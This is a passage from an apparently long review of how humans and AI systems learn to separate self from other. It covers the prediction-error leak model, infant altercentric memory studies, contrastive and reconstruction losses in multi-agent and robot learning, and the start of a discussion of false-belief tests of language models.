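The experiment supports the idea that shared experience blurs the boundary between self and other, but it doesn't test the identifiability argument directly. Half of the trials in the high-sharing game were still privileged or decoy trials, which is enough to reveal a leak. Participants also received no feedback, so they could not have learned that they had misjudged the manager and reduced their leak. Ereira and colleagues instead propose an associative mechanism, in which the brain comes to represent two signals more alike when they often occur together. They did not vary the timing of the two errors separately, so the proportion of shared trials is a proxy for it.

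### Error signals that belong to someone

The experiment built on earlier work by part of the same team. In *Agent-specific learning signals for self–other distinction during mentalising*, Ereira, Dolan and Kurth-Nelson (2018) recorded 38 adults playing much the same game, with a third of the trials shared. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity millisecond by millisecond. They chose sequences of sales in which the two agents' errors were uncorrelated even on shared trials. This was possible because the agents already held different beliefs.

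About 300 milliseconds after each sale, the activity pattern that reflected the size of a prediction error also indicated whose error it was. The brain may therefore not need to compute an error first and then work out whose it is. The effect was small, and the classifier's accuracy differed by as little as 1 percentage point, although the researchers caution that accuracy is a poor measure of effect size in this kind of analysis.

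A second version of the game replaced the manager with a cash register that stored the same kind of misleading information. Participants had to say what they would choose if they relied on its readout, and they did this as accurately as they had predicted the manager. However, the classifier could not distinguish the two kinds of error. About 550 milliseconds after the sale, it did detect a weaker difference between the two beliefs. So people can apparently keep two estimates separate without detectably separate error signals.

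*Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes three brain regions that tracked reward prediction errors whether the reward went to the participant, another person or nobody. The patterns of activity within those regions might still differ depending on who received the reward.

In the 2018 study, the best-fitting learning rule had no leak in either version of the game, so the researchers had to estimate each person's leaks from rules that fitted less well. People whose brain activity separated self from manager better than self from cash register also tended to leak less with the manager than with the register (a rank correlation of −0.43).

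### Later studies

Nobody appears to have repeated the training with high and low sharing. The closest later study is *A computational signature of self-other mergence in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Story, Ereira and colleagues, 2024). In it, 38 people with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable relationships and an unstable sense of self, and 74 other adults played the umbrella game. The researchers expressed the leak as a fraction of the learning rate, so that 1 means complete merging, and estimated it separately for each direction. The patients' own errors leaked into the manager's belief at an average of 0.14, compared with −0.01, effectively zero, in the control group. The difference was moderate (Cohen's d = 0.64). The leak in the other direction did not differ significantly between the groups.

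This shows that the leak model can pick up differences between people, within limits. When Story and colleagues simulated players with known leaks and then estimated those leaks from the simulated answers, the estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.63 and 0.53. All the control participants played online, while most of the patients played in person.

A different task gave nearly the opposite result. In *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder*, Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 50 patients and 53 controls choose how to split points with a partner, then predict a second partner's choices with feedback, then choose again with a third. The controls used their own preferences as a first guess about the second partner's, and afterwards shifted towards that partner's preferences. The patients mostly did neither,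 yet their predictions were not significantly less accurate (73% correct, compared with 77%). Starting from one's own preferences is reasonable when one knows nothing about a partner and will soon get feedback. In the umbrella game, participants know exactly what the manager has seen, so a leak between their own beliefs and the manager's can only do harm.

Separating self from other may not be a single ability. In *Comparing self–other distinction across motor, cognitive and affective domains*, Pronizius, Bukowski and Lamm (2024) tested 243 people on resisting imitation, taking another's viewpoint and judging another's feelings, and found no correlation between the three. An effect of shared experience on beliefs about umbrella sales may therefore not extend to goals or emotions.

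### From the leak to a trained network

We can infer little about machines from the human results alone. The samples were small and the effects modest, and all the participants were adults who had known since childhood that other people miss things. Training shifted a boundary they already had, whereas a network with random weights starts without one. Infants may be a better comparison, though they have biases of their own. A network also learns by reducing its loss, which the participants could not do.

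The identifiability argument carries over better because it doesn't depend on how brains work. Suppose a program learns α and λ by gradient descent, comparing the belief it attributes to a partner with the belief the partner reports. The partner learns at a rate of 0.2, and the program starts with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, which is complete merging. Since 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, the program's predictions on shared trials are perfect. The loss is therefore zero, and training on these trials changes neither parameter.

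Then the program sees a 1 that the partner misses. Starting from 0.5, it attributes a belief of 0.55 to the partner, who reports 0.5. The partner's prediction error was zero on this trial, so α did not contribute to the mistake, and training lowers only λ. On the next shared trials, α + λ is too small, so training raises both by the same amount. As the two kinds of trial alternate, λ falls towards 0 and α rises towards 0.2.

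With shared trials alone, *weight decay*, a common training technique, would favour merging. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the pair 0.1 and 0.1 has the smallest sum of squares of all positive pairs that add up to 0.2.

Real networks don't have a single weight for the leak, so this example shows only the general problem. When the training data fit more than one solution, something else determines which one the network learns, such as its architecture or starting weights. How often this problem arises in language models depends on what they train on. Novels resemble the low-sharing game, while conversations with an assistant look more like the high-sharing one, because both parties can read everything either one writes.

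Differing experience can also come from a system's own body, without any labels or reports from others. In *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others* (2022), Noguchi, Iizuka and colleagues trained a network to predict what a simulated robot would see next as it moved around a square arena where a second robot also stood. The network passed each image through two separate encoders and processed both streams with the same weights, but only the first stream also received the robot's own motor commands. During training, the network went without the encoded images 99% of the time, so it had to use those commands to track the robot's position.

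After training, the first stream represented the robot's own location and the second represented the other robot's. A given place produced the same activations in either stream, so the network used one code for location, and the stream identified which robot was there. Noguchi and colleagues then trained a decoder to reconstruct the robot's view from the first stream. When they applied it to the second stream, it produced roughly what the other robot would have seen, although the network had never received that view.

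The motor commands work as a contrastive signal because they predict the robot's own changes of position but not where the other robot stands. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that ordinary reward learning also supplies such a contrast. Noguchi and colleagues built the two streams into the network and did not vary how much its experience of itself and of the other robot differed, so the study cannot show how much difference the separation requires. They also do not expect the network to recognise a false belief. It learned where the other robot was and what could be seen from there, but the task never required it to remember what the other robot had missed.

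## How infants and adults come to separate their own view from another's

The adults in the umbrella game already knew that a manager in the back room misses sales, but infants have to learn that other people miss things at all. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists followed Jean Piaget in thinking that children begin by projecting their own view onto others. Three-year-olds who predict that Maxi will look in the box that really holds the chocolate seem to prove him right. But in later experiments that used tasks without language, infants as young as six months seemed to expect a person to act on what that person had last seen, even when the infants had seen more. This is puzzling because setting aside one's own view takes self-control, and infants, who have very little of it, seemed to succeed where three-year-olds fail.

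### The altercentric theory

In *Are infants altercentric?* (2020), the developmental psychologist Victoria Southgate proposed that young infants may have no strong view of their own to set aside. In her theory, infants encode an event better when someone else is attending to it. They also don't yet represent themselves as separate individuals, so their memory of what they saw alone is comparatively weak. When the two memories conflict, infants rely on the shared one. Suppose an infant and her mother watch a toy go into a red box, and the infant alone then sees it move to a blue one. She would remember the toy as being in the red box.

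She would also correctly expect her mother to look in the red box, without representing her mother's belief. She has only one belief, formed by following her mother's attention. This adoption is more complete than the leak equation describes, because the equation assumes two beliefs that influence each other. Adults usually show only the milder form, called altercentric interference, in which they keep their own view but take longer to report it when somebody nearby sees something different.

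Southgate argues that the bias helps infants learn. A baby who cannot yet crawl or handle much can't explore on her own, and whatever adults attend to is probably worth remembering.

### Where infants expect the object

Manea, Kampis and colleagues, including Southgate, tested the theory on 351 infants in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory* (2023). The infants watched an animation in which a ball travelled behind one screen and then behind another. One screen then dropped to reveal an empty space. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect, so an infant who remembers the ball's last position should look longer if it was the second screen that dropped.

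Eight-month-olds did this when nobody else was in the scene. In the critical version, an animated woman watched the ball go behind the first screen, and curtains hid her before the ball moved on. This reversed the result. The 64 infants who saw this version, half of them in an exact replication, looked longer when the first screen dropped, as if they expected the ball where the woman had seen it.

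Distraction doesn't explain this, because the infants watched the ball for about 82% of its second journey whether or not a woman had just disappeared. They seemed to remember the first journey instead, even though she was competing for their attention then and they watched the ball less.

The theory fits less well with the results of three other versions, in which the woman saw the ball reach its final position. She and the infant then agreed about where it was, so infants should have remembered its location well, but the eight-month-olds showed no expectation either way. In a later analysis, Manea and colleagues found that infants who divided their attention between the woman and the ball expected it in the right place, while those who mostly watched the ball did not. This fits the idea that infants remember what others attend to, but the team had not predicted this result.

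Twelve-month-olds no longer showed the bias. When the woman missed the second journey, they had no clear expectation about the ball. When she saw only the end of that journey, the infants remembered the ball's final position, by one of the two measures of looking. Some infants of this age may still follow the other person's view while others follow their own, so that the two groups' results cancel out.

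Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, measured surprise by pupil widening instead. They showed similar videos to 97 nine-month-olds and 79 eighteen-month-olds, but this time the object reappeared, either from its actual location or from its earlier one. When the agent had missed the move, the nine-month-olds' pupils widened more if the object reappeared from its actual location. The Bayes factor was about 16, meaning the data were about 16 times as likely if pupil responses to the two outcomes differed as if they did not. When the agent had seen the move, the pupils showed no such difference.

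At 18 months, the pattern reversed. The toddlers' pupils widened more when the object came out of the wrong place, but the difference lasted less than a second and disappeared when averaged over five seconds. Their eye movements are clearer evidence, because before the object reappeared, they looked mostly at its actual location, whatever the agent had seen.

In other videos, the agent reached for the object herself. The nine-month-olds' memory error should have helped them predict where an agent with a false belief would reach, but Tebbe and colleagues found no sign that it did. The 18-month-olds looked towards the object's actual location even when the agent could not have known it was there. By that age, the children had apparently stopped adopting the agent's view and started projecting their own onto her.

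The change may be gradual. In *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* (Kampis and Kovács, 2022), 96 fourteen-month-olds searched a box with their hands. In one version, an experimenter put two toys in the box and left the room, and a second experimenter took one out. The first experimenter came back, took out the other toy and let the infant search for 15 seconds. The infant knew the box was empty, but the first experimenter should have thought it still held a toy. In the comparison trial, she had stayed and seen both toys removed. Other versions changed what the infant knew, but within each version the infant knew the same thing in both trials.

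Infants searched 0.9 seconds longer on average when the experimenter should have believed that a toy remained (p = 0.012). The difference was 2.3 seconds for infants who had this trial first and −0.4 seconds for those who had it second. Infants never found a toy in either trial, so they may have searched less the second time. If the effect of belief was 0.92 seconds in both orders and searching fell by about 1.35 seconds on the second trial, the differences would be 2.27 and −0.43 seconds, almost exactly those observed. Comparing different infants on their first trial only, which avoids the order problem, also gave a significant effect (p = 0.029). A 14-month-old's search therefore still seems to depend a little on what somebody else believes, even if that belief no longer replaces the infant's own.

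### What might end the bias

Southgate expects the bias to fade as children form an idea of themselves. The usual test of whether a child has formed one is to secretly put a coloured mark on the child's face and see whether the child touches it when looking in a mirror. Children start to pass at around 18 months. Researchers have since adapted the test for AI agents.

The best evidence for a link comes from Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*. They showed 18-month-olds unfamiliar objects and said that each belonged either to the child or to a puppet called Sven. Later, each object appeared on a screen beside a slightly altered version, and the researchers counted a consistent preference for looking at the original as memory. The 37 children who failed the mirror test remembered Sven's objects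 but not their own. The 34 who passed tended to remember their own better, as adults do, though the evidence for this was weak. The groups were close in age and did not differ in self-control, so general maturity is unlikely to explain the difference.

In a second experiment with 82 children aged 20 to 40 months, most of whom recognised themselves, according to their parents, the children remembered their own objects but not the other person's. This supports the adult-like part of the result, better memory for one's own objects after self-recognition. The evidence for the more surprising part, better memory for Sven's objects before self-recognition, still comes only from the 37 children in the first experiment.

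Mirror self-recognition also develops too late to be what ends the location error in every child. About half of the 18-month-olds in this study failed the mirror test, yet 18-month-olds as a group remembered the hidden object's location correctly in the pupil study, and the error had already disappeared at 12 months. Earlier stages of self-awareness might end the error. In *Just Before I Recognize Myself*, infants who failed the mirror test still looked longer at their own face than at another child's. Tebbe and colleagues also gave some of their toddlers the mirror test, but had too few to tell whether the results were related to memory.

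The other possible explanation is that the bias fades as infants begin to act for themselves. A child who can crawl to a toy needs to know where it is, regardless of where her mother thinks it is. Kliesch (2025), in *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, points out that chimpanzees walk at three to five months and humans at eight to twelve, so human infants spend much longer acting through others, for instance by reaching for something until a parent hands it over. Infants who can already reach for objects pay less attention to social signals than those who cannot. This explanation fits the ages at which the bias fades, but neither Manea's team nor Tebbe's compared infants of the same age who could and could not crawl. Such a comparison would help to separate the effects of movement from those of self-awareness, since the two develop over much the same months.

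If the self does emerge in this way, it should create a new conflict. In an interview for CORDIS's *How do young children read minds*, Southgate says the new self-representation forces infants to face two competing versions of events. Tebbe and colleagues cite a study in which children who recognised themselves in a mirror showed stronger signs of such a conflict when an agent's view differed from theirs. Children would then first need to keep two views apart in their second year, and the three-year-olds who fail the Maxi test would still be learning to do so.

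### Failed replications

The puzzle that Southgate set out to explain may be smaller than it looked. One of its best-known sources was her 2007 study with Senju and Csibra, in which two-year-olds looked towards the place where an agent with a false belief would search. Southgate and Csibra later took part in an attempt to repeat the study with 160 children at two laboratories, using the original videos (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021, *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*). Only about half of the children looked to the right place even when no false belief was involved. If children don't anticipate the agent's action in that simpler case, where they look in the false-belief case is not evidence about whether they track beliefs.

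In 2018, Kulke and Rakoczy counted 65 published and unpublished studies of this kind and found more partial and failed replications than successful ones.

Supporters and critics of the early findings therefore designed a new test together. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, tested in 47 laboratories. The researchers started with the difference between knowing and not knowing, which is easier than false belief. In their animation, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches all of this or goes away and misses it. Then the bear enters the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers record which exit the viewer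 looks at.

*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) gives the full results, which were clear for adults. According to the fitted model, adults spent about 58% of their looking time on the exit nearest the mouse when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% when it did not. The second figure is below half, so adults apparently expected an ignorant bear to choose the wrong exit rather than choose at random. The four-year-olds in Saxe's bead example seemed to use a similar rule.

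Toddlers showed the opposite difference, which nobody had predicted. They looked at the mouse's exit about 56% of the time when the bear knew and 66% when it did not, and the Bayes factor for a difference was 21. Projection may explain their general preference for the mouse's exit, but not the difference between conditions, because projection alone would give the same figure in both. Perhaps a watching bear distracts toddlers from the mouse. Eight-month-olds in the ball experiment also did worse when the agent watched the ball reach its final position, and infants in other studies have performed at chance when an agent knows everything.

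Schuwerk and colleagues warn against concluding that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance. The mouse in their story moves twice because the team wanted to reuse the same events in a later false-belief test, and a simpler story might give a different result. Toddlers also anticipated correctly less often over the four practice trials, while adults improved. In another of Zimmer's studies, 27-month-olds could already distinguish the words "know" and "think" and preferred the more certain speaker.

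Even successful infant studies can be explained without assuming that infants track beliefs. A child could use the rule that people who saw an event will be right about it and people who missed it will be wrong, which gives the correct answer in most false-belief stories. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* discusses an older experiment in which children moved a mat to where they expected a character to appear. Children more often showed the pattern that fits belief understanding than its reverse, but 24 of 47 moved the mat to the full box whether or not the character knew what was in it. Other researchers have suggested that perceptual biases explain the infants' responses.

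The altercentric theory is one of these explanations, since an infant with only one memory of the ball attributes no belief to anyone. The failed replications therefore don't count directly against the memory error, which two different measures have detected. But they remove much of the reason to think the error helps infants predict other people's actions, and Tebbe and colleagues found no sign that it does. The evidence for the error also comes from a small group of researchers. Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann co-wrote the looking-time, pupil and mirror studies, and Southgate co-wrote two of them.

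### Two possible sources of contrast

Whenever it develops, the separation between self and other requires a signal that differs between them. The most basic one comes from the infant's own body. When a baby kicks with her leg in view, she feels and sees it move at the same moment. If F is the felt movement and S the seen one, P(S | F) and P(F | S) are both near 1. If F is instead her own smile and S her mother's, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.5, because her mother doesn't answer every smile and sometimes smiles first. Detecting such relations between one's actions and events is called *contingency detection*. It provides a contrastive signal without labels, much as the motor commands did for Noguchi's simulated robot.

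Infants are sensitive early on to contingencies between their movements and what they see. By two months, Kliesch notes, they learn to kick a foot to set a mobile moving. In 1985, Bahrick and Watson showed five-month-olds a live video of their own legs beside a video of another baby's legs. The infants looked longer at the other baby's legs. They also looked longer at an earlier recording of their own legs than at the live video, so they were responding to whether the movements matched their current ones, not to how the legs looked.

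This is good evidence that infants can distinguish their own moving body from other moving bodies by five months. But infants three or four months older still seem to remember a ball as being where somebody else saw it, so contingency detection doesn't seem to be enough for infants to separate their own view from another person's. An infant can use it to work out which leg is hers, but a belief about a hidden ball produces no sensation that she could match with anything. She has to see her mother act on a belief to discover that it differs from her own.

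Emotions raise a similar problem, because infants cannot see their own faces. In 1996, György Gergely and John Watson proposed that parents solve it through *marked mirroring*. When a baby is upset, her mother may return the expression in an exaggerated form, perhaps with raised eyebrows or a soothing voice. The exaggeration marks the sadness as not the mother's own, and the mother also doesn't behave as a sad person would. The baby can link the emotion to herself through contingency detection, by noticing that the display comes and goes with her own state. If the mother became truly upset instead, her expression would be unmarked, and the baby could take the distress to be her mother's.

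Marking is a contrastive signal in the full sense, because a parent expresses the same emotion differently depending on whether it is the parent's own or the baby's. Although it is called marked mirroring, it works against mirroring as defined here, because it helps the baby keep the two people's states apart. The evidence for marking is weaker than the evidence for contingency detection. Parents and infants do continually respond to each other, and Legerstee and Varghese found in 2001 that three-month-olds whose mothers mirrored their emotions more were better at distinguishing a live interaction from a replay. But this is a correlation, and mothers who mirror more probably differ in other ways too. A direct test would vary the exaggeration while keeping the timing constant, then measure whether infants treat the emotion as their own.

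Gergely and Watson also suggested that infants prefer perfect contingencies at first and switch at about three months to the high but imperfect ones that people provide. Bahrick and Watson's results fit this suggestion only loosely. Three-month-olds were divided in their preferences, and five-month-olds preferred the video whose movements had no relation to their own, unlike those of a responsive parent.

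### Projection and practice in adults

Adults have learned to separate their own view from other people's, but they still make both errors. In one well-known task, people detect a ball slightly faster when an onlooker who has nothing to do with the task believes it is there. Critics attributed this to the timing of a button press in the original version, but a later study corrected the timing and still found the effect.

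Projection also persists in adults. Kirsch and colleagues found that mothers projected their own sensations of touch most strongly onto their own child. The 68 mothers also rated touches they saw while nothing touched their own arm. The stronger projection onto their own child remained when measured against these ratings, so it did not come merely from how the material looked. Earlier work they review found more projection in children, adolescents and older adults than in young and middle-aged adults.

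Practice may make people better at separating their own view from another's. *Training social cognition* (Santiesteban, White and colleagues, 2012) tested this using people's tendency to copy movements they see. One group of adults watched a hand lift a finger and had to lift the same finger. A second group had to lift a different one. A third practised a self-control task that did not involve anyone else's movements. The next day, all three groups followed instructions from a "director" who stood behind a set of shelves and could not see everything on them. If the director asked for the small ball and the smallest one was hidden from him, the right response was to move the smallest ball he could see.

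The people who had practised not imitating did better at this than both other groups. Since the third group had also practised self-control, the benefit apparently came from keeping one's own action apart from another person's. The two finger tasks differ in much the same way as the two managers in the umbrella game. People who imitate see and make the same movement on every trial, while those who lift a different finger always see a movement that doesn't match their own. Training did not improve how well people explained characters' behaviour in short stories, a task that may not require them to hold back a competing view of their own.

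Later results are mixed. In 2016, De Guzman and colleagues found that practice at not imitating also increased people's responses to another person's pain. But in 2021, Bukowski and colleagues reported that socio-cognitive training changed how strongly people's own emotions and viewpoints stood out to them, not how well they distinguished self from other. Pronizius and colleagues found no correlation between different kinds of self-other distinction, which also gives little reason to expect that practice with one will improve the others.

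## Training objectives that separate agents from one another

Infants and adults have to find contrastive signals in their own bodies and in other people's behaviour, but a developer can also write one into a neural network's loss. The obvious choice is a *contrastive loss*, which pulls together the codes (the lists of numbers a network produces for its inputs) of matched items and pushes apart those of unmatched items. This separates self from other only if the developer chooses the pairs to do so, and in most work on agent modelling the pairs are chosen to distinguish something else.

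### The standard loss and the collapse it prevents

The usual version is InfoNCE, which dates from 2018. For a single item, the *anchor*, it is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ].

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the codes of the anchor and its match, the positive. The sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, which are usually the other items in the same training batch. Similarity is typically the cosine of the angle between two codes, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction is the probability that the network would pick the right match from all the candidates.

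Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.9 with its positive and 0.1 with each of two negatives, and τ is 0.5. The three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1.22, so the probability is 6.05 / 8.49 = 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If one negative also had a similarity of 0.9, the probability would fall to 0.45 and the loss would rise to 0.79.

The negatives guard against *representational collapse*, in which the network gives every input the same code. If the loss only pulled matches together, for example by penalising 1 − s⁺, a network could reduce it to zero by collapsing, without learning anything. Under InfoNCE, identical codes make all three candidates equally likely, so the loss is −log(1/3) ≈ 1.10, much higher than in the example.

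Other methods avoid collapse without negatives. A network that has to reconstruct different images from their codes can't use one code for all of them. TD-MPC2, a reinforcement learning program that Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024) describe in *Ego-Foresight*, predicts the code of the next image from the current code and the chosen action. Using the same code for every image would make that prediction perfect, but the program must also predict rewards from the codes, and training moves the prediction towards the target, not the reverse. A system that needs a contrast between self and other may therefore not need InfoNCE or any other loss with negatives.

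The choice of negatives also affects what the codes contain. A feature that the positive shares with every negative doesn't help the network pick out the positive, so encoding that feature doesn't reduce the loss.

### Separating episodes and partners

In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) tried a contrastive method, CARL, on agents that see only part of a game. One network encodes the agent's own trajectory (its observations and actions), and a second encodes the other agent's. The two agents' trajectories from the same episode, or round of the game, form the positive pair, and the other agent's trajectories from different episodes are the negatives. The loss therefore pulls the two agents' encodings together within an episode and pushes encodings from different episodes apart.

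Papoudakis and colleagues designed CARL as a comparison for their main method, LIAM, which uses no negatives. LIAM uses the agent's own history to reconstruct what the other agent currently sees and does. Like CARL, it needs the other agent's data only during training. They tested both methods in three games, each with ten possible policies for the other agents, and CARL received less reward. They attribute this to how easy CARL's matching task is. In a food-collecting game, for instance, both agents may see which square the partner is on. That square is enough to match the two trajectories, so the code contains little else. LIAM's loss also penalises mistakes about things that only the partner sees.

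In another game, each agent has to find the landmark of its own colour but can see only its partner's colour. The partner's view includes LIAM's colour, so to reconstruct that view, LIAM has to infer its own colour from how the partner responds to its messages. After ten steps, the inferred colour was correct more than 90% of the time. In one episode, LIAM first inferred that it was blue and moved towards the blue landmark, then corrected the inference and headed for the red one. An agent can apparently improve its self-model by modelling what another agent sees.

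The team also trained a version of LIAM that differed little from the original except that it reconstructed its own observations and actions instead of the partner's. It earned the least reward of the seven versions compared in the colour game. LIAM's training therefore contrasts the two agents even though it doesn't use a contrastive loss. CARL does use one, but that loss doesn't reward telling the two agents apart.

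Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model partners using only the agent's own observations. Their method, CLAM, takes two random stretches of these observations from one episode and blanks out some steps in one of them. The two stretches form the positive pair, and stretches from other episodes are the negatives. The partner keeps one policy throughout an episode but may change it in the next, so its policy helps to match the stretches. The agent's own policy is much the same in every episode, so it helps very little. CLAM therefore learns to separate partners from one another and largely ignores the agent's own policy. The separation is imperfect because, with ten equally likely partner policies, about one negative in ten comes from an episode with the same kind of partner.

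CLAM scored higher than the alternatives in a food-collecting game, a chase and two *StarCraft* battles in which one teammate worked against the team. It beat reinforcement learning without an agent model by at least 28%, and won about three times as many battles. In the chase, Ma and colleagues trained a separate program to predict the pursuers' next moves. When given CLAM's code, the program was right about half the time after ten steps and over 70% of the time after thirty, compared with less than 50% throughout without the code. Each pursuer had five possible moves, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

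CLAM also beat LIAM, but the two methods use different kinds of network as well as different losses, so the result doesn't show that a contrastive loss works better than reconstruction. In both studies, the agents faced the same set of partner policies in testing as in training, so neither study shows how well the codes work with policies the agents haven't trained with.

More recent methods use contrastive losses for other purposes. *R3DM* (2025) separates roles within a team, such as those of drones fighting fires in different buildings. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) separates goals the team reached from random goals, and gives all the agents the same policy. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates recorded trajectories to sort them by behaviour. None of these losses treats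 the agent itself differently from other agents.

### Separating one's own body from everything else

Robotics has come closer to a loss that identifies the self, although it identifies only the robot's body. *Grounding Bodily Awareness in Visual Representations for Efficient Policy Learning* (Wang and Lin, 2025) trains simulated robot arms to imitate demonstrations from camera images. A vision network divides each image into small patches and computes a code for each. A separate program labels the robot's pixels, and these labels are used to identify the patches that show mostly robot. An *inter-token* contrastive loss (a token here is a patch) then pulls the codes of body patches together, pulls the codes of the surrounding patches together, and pushes the two groups apart. Wang and Lin added this loss to the ordinary imitation loss.

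With one type of policy, the extra loss raised success at opening a box from 9% to 30%, at closing a microwave from 4% to 15%, and at lifting a cube from 53% to 63%. It did not help on two of the eight tasks. The robot closed a drawer 71% of the time with or without it, and never put rubbish in a bin. A second type of policy improved by 1 to 13 percentage points on each of the five tasks tested. Adding a reconstruction loss instead made the first type of policy worse on five of the eight tasks. The opposite happened with CARL and LIAM, so neither kind of loss is better in general.

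These scenes contained only one robot, and the labels already identified which pixels were its body. A robot without labels has to discover this. Nagai, Kawai and Asada (2011), in *Emergence of mirror neuron system*, pointed out that a widely accepted model of how infants link their own actions to other people's could not tell the two apart, because its sensory input was too simple. Their own model starts with coarse vision, in which the two look alike, and learns to distinguish them as its vision sharpens. In *Proprioceptive Feedback Plays a Key Role in Self-Other Differentiation* (Zhang and Nagai, 2018), eight humanoid robots watched one another perform a set of movements, and the researchers tried to identify the self from what the robots had learned. *Proprioception* is the sense of one's own joint positions, so it gives a robot information only about its own body.

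In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) had a robot wave its arm and learn to predict where its hand would appear in the camera image. Correct predictions added to its evidence that the hand was its own. After about ten seconds of learning, the robot recognised itself in a mirror in all 100 trials, from ten different positions. It also correctly rejected a similar robot that made the same movements with random delays, and a person who tried to copy it.

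The robot would still mistake a perfectly synchronised partner for itself, as expected from the identifiability argument. Lanillos and colleagues also noticed unplanned mirroring. The robot moved its arm to reduce the difference between where it expected to see its hand and where it saw one. When the hand in view belonged to someone else, the robot sometimes followed it, as if imitating it. In the published algorithm, the robot computes the probability that the hand is its own, but its motor commands don't depend on that probability, so it could correctly classify the hand as someone else's and still copy it.

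Ego-Foresight, the main method of Nunes and colleagues, also treats whatever the agent can predict from its planned actions as self. It encodes a few camera frames and splits the code into a large part for the scene and a small part for the agent. A second network uses the planned actions to update only the agent's part. A decoder then combines the updated part with the old scene code to reconstruct a future frame, and the loss is the squared pixel error. Any change between the frames has to be encoded in the small part, which has room only for the most predictable changes, mostly the agent's own movements.

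In one task, the robot picked up a hammer, and Ego-Foresight predicted the hammer's movement along with the arm's. A fixed label for the robot's body would have excluded the hammer. In another task, the arm opened a door. Ego-Foresight predicted the arm's movement but left the door almost still in its prediction, because the door didn't move consistently with the arm from one episode to the next.

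Nunes and colleagues added this loss to two reinforcement learning algorithms. The first improved on 21 of 26 simulated tasks and got worse on none, and the second, TD-MPC2, improved on eight of ten. The method did better overall than an earlier one that receives the robot's outline from the simulator. Enlarging the agent's part of the code reduced performance, possibly because the network then began predicting the surroundings too.

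All these tasks involved a single agent. A partner who always responded to a given action by the robot in the same way would be as predictable as the hammer, so Ego-Foresight might well encode the partner as part of the robot.

In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) put a second body in the scene with the robot. The robot receives its own joint angles and the outlines of both bodies from an outside camera, with no label showing which outline is its own. The network compares the joint angles with both outlines and blends the outlines' codes, giving much more weight to the better match. The InfoNCE loss then trains the network to make the code for the joint angles similar to the blend from the same moment and dissimilar to blends from other moments. The second body never serves as a negative example. The network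 learns to ignore it because its shape changes independently of the robot's joints.

The robot picked its own outline 99.7% of the time beside a person and 99.5% beside an identical simulated robot. When the researchers averaged over the two outlines instead of favouring the better match, accuracy fell to 75% and 96% respectively. The general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same scenes and joint angles, scored between 43% and 63%, where chance is 50%. The two-robot test was easier in one respect, because the researchers paired the robots' poses at random, so the robots never moved in step. Moving in step would have fooled the robot in front of the mirror.

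Chen and colleagues then used the chosen outlines to train a three-dimensional model of the robot's body, and deliberately swapped some outlines for the other body's. With correct outlines, the model's overlap with the true body was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a tenth of them swapped, the overlap fell to 0.87 and a faint trace of the other body appeared in the model. With half swapped, the labels gave no information about which body was which, and the overlap was 0.11. This resembles adoption, since part of the other ends up in the self-model, but the robot takes over a shape rather than a belief or a way of behaving.

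### The missing experiment

Several of these studies trained a system with and without a term that marks the self or the other agent, but they measured rewards or task success. Lanillos and colleagues saw mirroring but did not count how often it happened. No study up to late 2026 appears to have measured projection or adoption in agents trained with and without a term that separates self from other agents. Higher scores are a poor substitute for those measurements, because an agent that usually sees what its partner sees can score well while projecting in the few cases where their views differ.

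The experiment would not be hard to set up. Two copies of an agent could play the same games, one of them trained with a LIAM-style term for reconstructing the partner's view. The other would need an equally demanding extra task unrelated to the partner, such as reconstructing the map, because extra tasks often improve learning whatever they are about. The test episodes would include events that only one of the agents sees, so that researchers could estimate the leak in each direction. They should also vary how often the two agents see different things during training, because the LIAM-style term should not reduce the leak at all if both always see the same things.

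## Tests of theory of mind in language models

Researchers have looked for theory of mind in language models far more often than in game-playing agents, partly because false-belief stories are already text. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews the dispute that followed.

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models two kinds of false-belief story. In one kind, as in the Maxi test, an object moves while a character is away. In the other, a character reads a misleading label, such as "chocolate" on an opaque bag of popcorn. In the version of the study published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded either that theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in the models or that the classic tests don't measure it.

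Tomer Ullman, who co-wrote the review, replied in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. Models that had passed the original still predicted that she would believe the label. A model that worked out what she could see should not have made this mistake.

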